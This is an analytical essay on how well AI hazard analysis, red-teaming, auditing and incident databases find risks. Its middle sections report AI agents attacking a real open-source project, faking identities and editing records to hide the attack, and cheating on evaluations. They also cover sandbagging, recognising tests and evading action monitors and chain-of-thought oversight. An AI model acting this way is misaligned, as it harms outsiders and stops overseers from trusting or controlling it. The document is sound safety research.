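The last step is becoming difficult. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. To judge what the model could not do, it relied partly on background trends and on information from Anthropic. Results also depend on elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports in a summary of its work that agents' measured capability changes when they can use more computing power. Testing can therefore prove that a model has an ability more easily than it can prove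 that the model lacks one, because a failed attempt may only reflect too little computing power or a poor prompt.

Red teaming is less structured. Testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, follow up whatever looks promising and record what they find. They can discover hazards that nobody listed, but they have no table of cells to complete, so they need another way to decide when to stop. One option is an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

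chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ kinds found exactly once ÷ total findings

If a team has recorded 200 failures and 10 kinds have turned up only once, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 5%. This estimate assumes that failures are found roughly at random, but red teams don't search at random. It also applies only to more searching of the same sort, so a low figure may mean that the testers have run out of ideas.

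In automated auditing, language models do much of the searching. Petri, a tool that AISI has used, starts from short descriptions of situations to explore. An auditor model invents the setting, plays the user and makes up the results of any software tools that the tested model calls. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model then reads the transcripts and scores them for worrying behaviour. This makes it easy to try hundreds of situations, although people usually choose the starting descriptions and the kinds of behaviour to score.

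Researchers can measure how much an audit misses by testing it on models with planted flaws. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an automated investigator uncovered a model's planted objective in 13% of attempts. The figure rose to 42% when another agent combined the results of many investigations. A separate red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. These figures are a reason not to rely on one audit, but they don't give a detection rate for real models. A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in training, and the researchers knew there was something to find.

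An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part. In a later round of such tests, AISI cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

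### GPT-4o: a known hazard without a test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model, as well as flattering people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

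OpenAI had already listed sycophancy as something to avoid. Its first post, as copied on the online reference site Longterm Wiki, links to a section on avoiding sycophancy in the Model Spec of 11 April, two weeks before the update. But OpenAI's release process included no evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Roth reported in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update* that some expert testers thought the model seemed "slightly off", but the company went ahead anyway.

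Users then noticed the problem quickly. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so they tried far more situations in a day than any test team could. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributes the problem partly to OpenAI's use of short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up ratings. This helps to explain why the trial was misleading, since people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly.

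OpenAI had identified sycophancy as a hazard in general terms, but had not worked out how a change in training might cause it or what measurement would reveal it, so a longer hazard list would not have prevented this release. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI concluded it should test such behaviour as it would any other safety risk.

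### Emergent misalignment: a hazard that was hard to derive

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When they then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes recommended dangerous actions or claimed that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a selected set of questions. The fine-tuned version gave them about 20% of the time, and Longterm Wiki puts the figure for the later GPT-4.1 at about 50%.

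An analyst using FMEA could easily have written a row for this training data, with "examples contain insecure code" as the failure and "the model writes insecure code" as the effect. That row would have given the analyst no reason to expect advice about poisons or hostility towards people. The researchers found the effect by accident, in models they had trained for another study. Before publication, they asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results that included the real ones, and the respondents found the real ones very surprising. Specialists reviewing the analysis would therefore probably have missed the omission.

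Two variations show how narrow the conditions can be. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. When the model learned to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, it gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present. A tester who did not know the phrase could ask thousands of ordinary questions without finding the misalignment.

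Later work made the hazard easier to look for. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related effect without adding bad advice to the training data, in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning. Developers can now list "narrow training causes broad misbehaviour" as a hazard and test for it after every fine-tuning run, which few people had any reason to do before 2025.

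### The AISI incident: an accepted risk that had grown

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks in which an agent has to find protected data. It gave the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, as was normal for its cyber tests. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

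AISI's *Incident Report* gives an unusually open account of what the testers had expected. They ran the agents in isolated virtual machines, which protected AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. They had also judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. They had not expected agents to use the connection against real people, and gave no instruction against it because none had seemed necessary.

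Earlier reports had warned of similar but milder behaviour. A week before the discovery, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models reached real systems during tests. It identifies biased reasoning and recklessness as recurring problems, and Anthropic had described milder forms of both in earlier safety documents. The testers could have predicted something close to the incident by considering these tendencies together with an open connection, but this is much easier to see afterwards.

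The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team discovered it on 28 July, when they noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Nobody was monitoring the agents' conduct during the runs. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed all 122. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, and nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5. An agent that had avoided Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

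In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the situation with simulated tools. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits, so testers who only asked the model for its judgement would have missed the hazard. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

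They also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
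| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The test readily found the behaviour once people knew what to look for. The reasons in the last column, taken from the models' written reasoning, matter as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might score higher where attacks are easier.

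### Models that recognise tests

Test results are informative about ordinary use only if the model behaves similarly in both. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes capability evaluations from propensity evaluations, which measure what a model tends to do, and explains that a model may act less dangerously when it recognises either kind. It could deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well on a propensity test.

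Recognition is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in a pre-release test that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs. The effect on a measured rate can be large. If r is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, then

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

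Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves in 20% of the others. The measured rate is 0.04 × 20% = 0.8%, and a team that ran 100 tests would have a 45% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. These rates are invented, and a model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. But the example shows why testers need to know how recognition changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, though the company reported that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2.

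Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The later Claude models in the table above attacked far less but raised that possibility much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment rather than to recognition of the test.

The error can also go the other way, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would avoid in reality. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its rate of 32% hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had also described real people as simulated while attacking them.

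Testers have relied heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, to detect both problems. This is becoming less reliable. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, the model solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes; for models tested earlier, the figure was at most six minutes. Testers who read the model's chain of thought may therefore see only part of the process that led to an action.

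Monitoring of actions has become less effective too. In the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an actions-only monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

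### What can a developer infer from a search?

A discovered hazard is the clearest result, because one confirmed case is enough to add it to the list of known hazards. Drawing conclusions about undiscovered hazards requires more assumptions.

A developer can sometimes estimate an upper limit on how often a specific behaviour occurs. If testers see no case in 300 runs, the rule used for cars gives a rate below about 1%. This holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, the model does not act differently in tests, and the judge recognises the behaviour when it happens. AISI's runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. A rate just below 1% would also still mean many cases when a model handles millions of tasks a day. The limit applies only to the behaviour the testers counted, so it can't show that the list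 of hazards has no other gaps.

A search of past records can support a stronger claim, because the records are finite. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cyber tests, and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then ran a simple filter for signs of internet access on about 481 million transcripts, and a Claude model read the 9.2 million that the filter selected. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is good evidence that those transcripts contain few other similar incidents, although the team already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. The search gives no evidence about incidents that leave no sign of internet access, or about what the next model will do.

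Ordinary use adds situations that testers did not think of, and models are less likely to treat it as a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviours of Claude Mythos Preview appeared only after a 24-hour review for alignment problems, when Anthropic's staff used the model under monitoring. A developer can therefore release a model in stages, first to a small group with limited permissions, and widen access as monitored use accumulates. Each stage supports a claim about use of the same kind and scale, provided the monitors can recognise a hazard nobody has identified before.

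## Is the record of AI incidents mature enough to supply hazard checklists?

Monitoring and ordinary use reveal hazards that a system's developers did not foresee, and engineers often use checklists to warn later projects about them. After an accident, investigators work out the cause, and someone turns it into a question that later teams have to answer about their own systems. Suppose a reactor exploded because its contents began to decompose at a temperature the designers thought safe. The question for other plants might be "Has anyone measured the temperature at which this mixture starts to decompose?" A HAZOP team could easily miss this hazard, because the design intent itself was wrong.

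A completed checklist supports the claim that the team considered the known hazards of this kind of system. This is weaker than the claim that all the hazards have been found, but a reviewer can check it by reading the answers.

### Checklists for chemical plants and self-driving cars

The US National Academies' chapter *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment* reproduces part of a checklist for chemical plants. It includes questions such as whether the plant could use a less hazardous raw material or store less of the current one. For each question, the team records whether it applies, what could change, whether the change is feasible and what it recommends. Investigators can ask the same questions after an accident. The chapter also cites work that used case histories to improve HAZOP.

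Chemical engineers have many case histories to draw on. US rules require companies to investigate every incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a highly hazardous chemical in the workplace. The independent US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board also investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Researchers have looked for common lessons in about 60 of its reports and in 364 accident descriptions from a Japanese database.

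Even this record has weaknesses. According to the National Academies, Kletz and Amyotte complain that investigation reports often cover only the event that triggered an accident, not whether the plant could have avoided the hazard altogether. A checklist based on such reports might include inspecting a valve more often, but not asking why the plant holds so much of the chemical behind it.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires the manufacturer to produce a safety case and supplies long lists of "prompts", topics for the case to address. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, compares UL 4600 with a standard for infusion pumps that helps ensure nobody overlooks a list of possible hazards. If such a list includes allergic reactions to the casing, it would catch a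 hazard of the insulin pump that HAZOP, FMEA and STPA could all miss.

UL makes only modest claims for its lists. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), covers light road vehicles in detail but makes no specific attempt to provide extensive prompts for other applications. The scope of the 2023 edition, reproduced in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptably complete safety case. In that scope, UL treats the lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to add items for their own vehicle and its driving conditions.

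### How much experience do the AI databases hold?

A checklist drawn from past incidents can include most known hazards only if many comparable systems have been in use, people have reported what went wrong, investigators have found out why, and new systems resemble the old ones.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the best-known public records of AI incidents. Contributors to the AI Incident Database submit mostly news articles, which human editors group into incidents. The database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort news coverage. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", which here means events that could plausibly have led to an incident.

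These totals overstate the experience with any one kind of system. In September 2026, the newest entries in the AI Incident Database included reports that a police officer tracked a woman with a licence-plate reader, that a medical transcription tool added false drug use to a patient's record, and that an attacker used ChatGPT to plan a 2024 knife attack. Each could suggest a useful question, but the questions would belong on three quite different checklists.

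The OECD's total also includes many duplicates. Its software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count a later article about the same event as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's records for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

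The databases still miss far more cases than they double-count. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 where users sought support about self-harm, and in about 4 million in 2025. The total number of such conversations rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from about 60% to 33%. These figures are rough and depend on other chatbots behaving like ChatGPT, but even if they were far off, the databases would contain only a tiny fraction of the cases.

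### What gets reported?

An incident has to pass six filters to enter a public database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database's maintainers must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If half the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only 1.6% would pass all six.

A checklist needs only one good report of each kind of hazard, so underreporting matters less for a checklist than for statistics. But some kinds of hazard are much less likely than others to be recorded. A shocking reply from an American chatbot can become news within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces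 the model before anyone names the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, likewise warns that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

Companies rarely disclose harm from AI in their annual reports. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski (2026) used language models to search 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies, starting in 2020. Only seven disclosed any harm from AI, although 41.2% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI as a risk. Developers may know of many more incidents. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents, most of them not known to have caused harm. Few of these can be in the AI Incident Database, which covers AI incidents of every kind and had only reached number 1697 at the time.

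The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, now require some reports of AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the two laws.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A handful of frontier developers |
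| Events | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
| Deadline | Under Article 73, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

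Starting in 2027, New York's RAISE Act will apply California's definition. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

These duties will probably add little to public checklists, because neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports. The European definition also excludes near misses. The attack on an open-source project during AISI's July 2026 tests caused no known harm, so it probably would not have counted under that definition. Under SB 53, an event without harm counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

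### Do the entries explain causes?

A developer cannot do much with an incident like "A chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself" as a checklist item without knowing why it happened. The cause might be a weak filter, a very long conversation, or training that rewarded agreement, and each calls for a different checklist question.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need, including logs of the agent's activity and details of the system and its tools. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor contain none of these, because they draw on news articles. Even the name of the model is often missing. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks published reports of cyberattacks in which attackers used or may have used AI, names the model in only 119 of 289 cases.

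The AI Incident Database lets editors label causes using one of its several classification schemes. One scheme has separate labels for "known" and "potential" causes, so editors can show when a cause is uncertain. But Sidhu and colleagues report that no scheme's labels cover the full database. Researchers have also used language models to infer causes from incident reports, but these are only possible causes until someone with access to the logs checks them.

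Better reporting forms could help. In 2025, the OECD published a common framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. The criteria include whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, whether people relied on it too much or misused it, and what failed in the data, the model or the wider system. The European Commission's draft form starts with broader questions, such as what went wrong and the likely cause, and covers the root cause only in a final report. These forms collect better information only if people fill them in, and the person reporting may not know the answers.

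Developers can investigate incidents much more thoroughly because they have the logs. AISI used its logs to reconstruct its own incident in detail. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). A few good investigations may be more useful for writing a checklist than thousands of news summaries, but so far the companies mostly choose which investigations to publish.

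### When would new incidents stop being surprising?

Engineers can plot a discovery curve to see whether incidents still reveal new types of hazard. The curve shows the number of hazard types found so far against the number of incidents recorded. It is steep at first, when almost every incident is of a new type, and flattens as more incidents repeat earlier types. Its slope is the chance that the next incident will be of a new type, so Good's estimate for red teams applies here too.

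Suppose 1,000 chatbot incidents fall into 40 types, 5 of which have occurred only once. The curve of types against incidents then has a slope of about 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%, so the next 100 incidents will probably add no more than one type. This is good evidence that the record includes most of the commonly reported hazards of those chatbots. But the curve would be just as flat if a whole class of harm never reached the database, and a type too rare to have appeared may be worse than all the others.

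A flat curve can become steep again when the systems change. Suppose 20% of incidents now come from a new product, an agent that can spend its users' money, and 30% of the agent's incidents are of new types. The slope becomes:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.4%

New types now turn up about 13 times as often as the old curve suggested.

The record of AI-assisted hacking has already changed in this way. *AI Hacking Incidents* distinguishes attacks in which AI only assisted a person from those in which AI did some of the work itself. The second kind made up none of the 27 attacks recorded for 2024, 13 of 80 in 2025, and 79 of 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. An analyst who applied the 3/n rule at the end of 2024 would have put the share of the second kind below about 11%, but in 2026 it was 45%. The website counts published reports, so some of the rise may reflect more interest in AI attacks. Still,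 a checklist based on the 2024 record would have had no example of a kind of attack that soon became common.

The shape of the discovery curve also depends on the categories used. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database, started with ten harm categories and added three that the original ten didn't specifically cover: psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a scheme based on the technology that preceded transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now classify most incidents as "other". The discovery curve would then stay flat even though most incidents were new in important ways.

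Revising the categories solves this but makes it harder to compare one year with another, unless someone reclassifies all the old incidents. News summaries may not contain enough detail for that.

### A checklist drawn from the literature

The MIT AI Risk Repository takes its entries from documents about AI risks rather than from accidents. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks and copied out every category and subcategory. The March 2026 version has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

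This approach can include a hazard before it has hurt anyone, which matters for risks too serious to discover through an accident. Combining the documents also helps. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, even the most thorough document in the first version missed about 30% of the risks found across all of them.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) gives the approximate number of entries in each release. (The rounded figures add up to more than the current total.)

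| Release | Documents added | Entries added | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 770 | 18 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 | 23 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 | 67 |
| December 2025 | 9 | 200 | 22 |

The entries overlap, so their number can keep growing at the same pace even if few of them are new hazards. For example, "Privacy risks" and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" count separately, so a document that divides its subject finely can add many entries without adding a new hazard. The repository also sorts its entries into broader subdomains, and the number of these has barely changed. An early description, *AI Risk Repository*, has 23, and the current page, MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, has 24. The collection therefore looks far from complete if we count entries and nearly complete if we count subdomains.

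Neither the subdomains nor the individual entries make a very good checklist. The subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" is so broad that a team could answer it without learning anything about its own system. Many of the 1,725 entries are vague or repeat one another, and Slattery and colleagues excluded 87 from their classification by cause because the entries did not describe a risk.

The repository also reflects what authors chose to write about. Risks from interactions among several AI systems appear in only 7% of the frameworks, although teams of agents are now in use and have already caused problems. Agreement among documents is weak evidence because their authors read one another's work. Some entries come from experience. Two of the nine documents added in December 2025 analysed real incidents, 499 in one and 135 in the other. But most of those incidents were public, so they had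 passed through the same kind of filters as the incidents in the databases.

A team that works through the repository can reasonably claim to have considered the main risks in the published literature up to a certain date. In a chemical plant, a completed checklist supports the claim that the team considered the hazards revealed by experience with similar systems, but working through the repository does not support that claim.

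### Preventing repeats

An early checklist can be useful without being complete. A developer that reads about GPT-4o's sycophancy can add a test for it before the next release, even if the incident record is unrepresentative and the discovery curve has not flattened. Aviation has long used incident reports in this way. NASA's voluntary reporting system collects them from people who work in aviation, although *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or whether they are increasing.

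*The Agent Incident Registry* proposes a similar resource for AI agents. Every entry must include fields for how the agent failed, and a field without supporting evidence stays marked as missing. This should help developers tell an unknown cause from an absent one.

A checklist prevents more repeats when the people who write it understand the cause of the original incident. The National Academies describe a case from the sociologist Andrew Hopkins in which investigators traced air traffic controllers' procedural errors to the software on their consoles, but the response was more training. A checklist item about training would have left that software in place. Similarly, after AISI's incident, an item about limiting internet access would probably prevent more repeats than "tell agents not to attack real people's projects", because in the later replays Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an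 explicit instruction not to.

A checklist can also narrow the search for hazards. Analysts with 200 items to answer may have little time or energy to look for hazards that aren't listed, and reviewers who see every item answered may assume the search is complete. An AI checklist drawn from incident records will tend to list the dramatic, visible harms that pass the reporting filters. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that lists of AI risks reflect people's choices about what to name and measure, and that these choices affect which harms get attention first. They don't measure this effect, but the gaps in the incident databases make their argument plausible.

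A team can reduce this danger by looking for hazards before it opens the checklist and by recording which hazards came from the list. If every hazard in the finished analysis came from the list, a reviewer should ask whether anyone looked for others.

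## How much do hazard analyses find when someone checks?

Bloomfield and Rushby want a method's historical record to count as evidence, but hazard analysis has little such record. Nobody has a full list of a real system's hazards to check an analysis against, so researchers compare the analysis with a second team's list, the results of other methods, or accidents. These comparisons can reveal hazards the analysis missed, but not those also missing from whatever it is compared with.

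### Two contractors and one requirement

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports an unusually well-matched comparison of two competing contractors. The UK Ministry of Defence had paid both to develop proposals for the same equipment, which was to be fitted to a mobile platform on land. Both worked to the same user requirement and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and their experience of similar projects. Their safety engineers had similar qualifications, and they recorded almost the same time, 344 and 350 hours, for three tasks related to hazard identification.

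An independent safety auditor compared the two hazard logs halfway through this phase of the project, and another auditor compared them again at the end without seeing the earlier results.

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in contractor 1's log | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards in contractor 2's log | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards in both logs | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards in at least one log | 56 | 46 |

Some of the unmatched hazards were ordinary. One contractor had listed excessive vibration but not inadequate ventilation, and the other had done the reverse. Caseley and colleagues say that such gaps show how difficult it is to identify even simple hazards, although it would be easy to criticise both teams.

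The final comparison is more troubling for an argument from process, because a Ministry assessor judged that both contractors' safety work exceeded the required minimum, yet each log lacked five or six hazards that the other contractor had listed. Some of these hazards may have existed in only one of the two designs, but the Ministry took the differences seriously enough to tell the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions.

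### Estimating the hazards that neither team listed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and counting the tagged animals in a later catch. Caseley and colleagues applied this technique, called capture-recapture, to the two logs.

Let N be the unknown total number of hazards, N₁ and N₂ the numbers that the two contractors found, and N₁₂ the number that both found. Suppose contractor 1 was equally likely to find a hazard whether or not contractor 2 had found it. Its share of contractor 2's list should then be about the same as its share of all the hazards:

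N₁₂ ÷ N₂ ≈ N₁ ÷ N

Rearranging gives the estimate:

N ≈ N₁ × N₂ ÷ N₁₂

At the midpoint, the estimated total is 45 × 33 ÷ 22 = 67.5 hazards. The contractors had listed 56 between them, so about 11 or 12 were missing from both logs. Contractor 1 had found about 67% of the estimated total and contractor 2 about 49%. At the end, the estimated total is 40 × 41 ÷ 35 ≈ 46.9. The contractors had listed 46 between them, so only about one hazard was missing from both logs. Their shares of the estimated total had risen to about 85% and 88%.

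A little algebra shows where the estimate of missing hazards comes from:

missing from both ≈ (only in log 1) × (only in log 2) ÷ (in both)

For the midpoint, this gives 23 × 11 ÷ 22 = 11.5. The estimate depends entirely on how much the two lists disagree, so two identical lists would give an estimate of zero missing hazards, however short they were.

The formula therefore depends heavily on the two searches being independent. Caseley and colleagues give the example of one team that finds 30 hazards and another that finds 20, all of which the first team also found. The estimated total is 30, which would be right if the larger list were complete. But the second team may have searched cursorily and found only the easy hazards. When the same hazards are easy for both teams, their lists overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low, and it leaves out entirely any hazards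 that neither team is able to find.

The two contractors in the defence comparison had the same requirement, standard and techniques. This made the comparison fair, but it also made their analyses less likely to be independent, because both contractors probably found many of the same hazards easy to identify.

Other errors push the estimate up. The contractors were designing different equipment, and the formula counts any hazard that exists in only one design as an omission by the other contractor. Caseley and colleagues say that design differences explained some of the disagreement.

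The auditors also had to decide which entries meant the same thing. They could easily match two descriptions of the same function operating inadvertently. It was harder to match "high audible noise level" with "exposure to excessive noise", since the first might also refer to noise that reveals a friendly position to the enemy. Matching was hardest when one entry corresponded to several. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals.

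These decisions affect the estimate because the number of matches is its denominator. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the final estimate would have been about 55 hazards instead of 47. And since a different auditor did each comparison, some of the apparent improvement may have come from more generous matching. Caseley and colleagues think the analyses may have matured, and note that one log had shrunk by five entries while the other had grown by eight. The analyses probably did improve, but it is hard to say by how much.

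The midpoint figures above leave out some optional enhancements that the Ministry later abandoned. Including them adds one hazard to contractor 1's log and seven to contractor 2's, with no new matches, and raises the estimated total to about 84. The contractors agreed least about the part of the requirement that was least settled, but eight hazards are too few to prove much.

Caseley and colleagues suggest, based on this project and earlier work, that identifying 85–86% of hazards early in a project may be a reasonable result. In this project, however, the contractors reached that level only at the end of the phase. The percentage also counts every hazard equally, regardless of severity. The contractors agreed on the severity of only 23 of the 35 hazards in both final logs. For two hazards, they chose opposite ends of the scale, "negligible" and "catastrophic". Most of the large differences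 had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one design.

### Teams, methods and accidents as yardsticks

In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas (1985) compared HAZOP's findings with parallel analyses of the same object, the findings of other methods, and records of real accidents. Caseley and colleagues give his measures as fractions and report the results for HAZOP.

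| Measure | Definition | Result for HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Hazards one team found ÷ hazards found by anyone in the experiment | 100% in only one of three experiments |
| Coverage | Hazards the method found ÷ all hazards found in the experiment that belong to the method's search pattern | 89% |
| Validity | Hazards in accident reports that the method also found ÷ all hazards in the accident reports | 71% |

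Reliability fell as low as 50% when the comparison included deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and "determining factors" (constant weaknesses in safety). So teams that agree on a hazard may still disagree about how it could arise. This matters because engineers design many controls for particular causes.

Suokas uses "coverage" in a stricter sense than the one used so far. A HAZOP team gets full coverage in the earlier sense by discussing every cell of its table, but Suokas counts only the hazards the team recognises. His 89% means that analysts using HAZOP overlooked about one in nine of the known hazards that its guidewords should have led them to.

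His validity measure can detect blind spots too, because accidents can involve hazards that a method does not look for. This may partly explain why the figure is lower, but the two percentages refer to different sets of hazards, so the difference between them does not measure the size of HAZOP's blind spots. Both percentages probably also overstate completeness, because neither includes hazards that no method found and that have not yet caused an accident.

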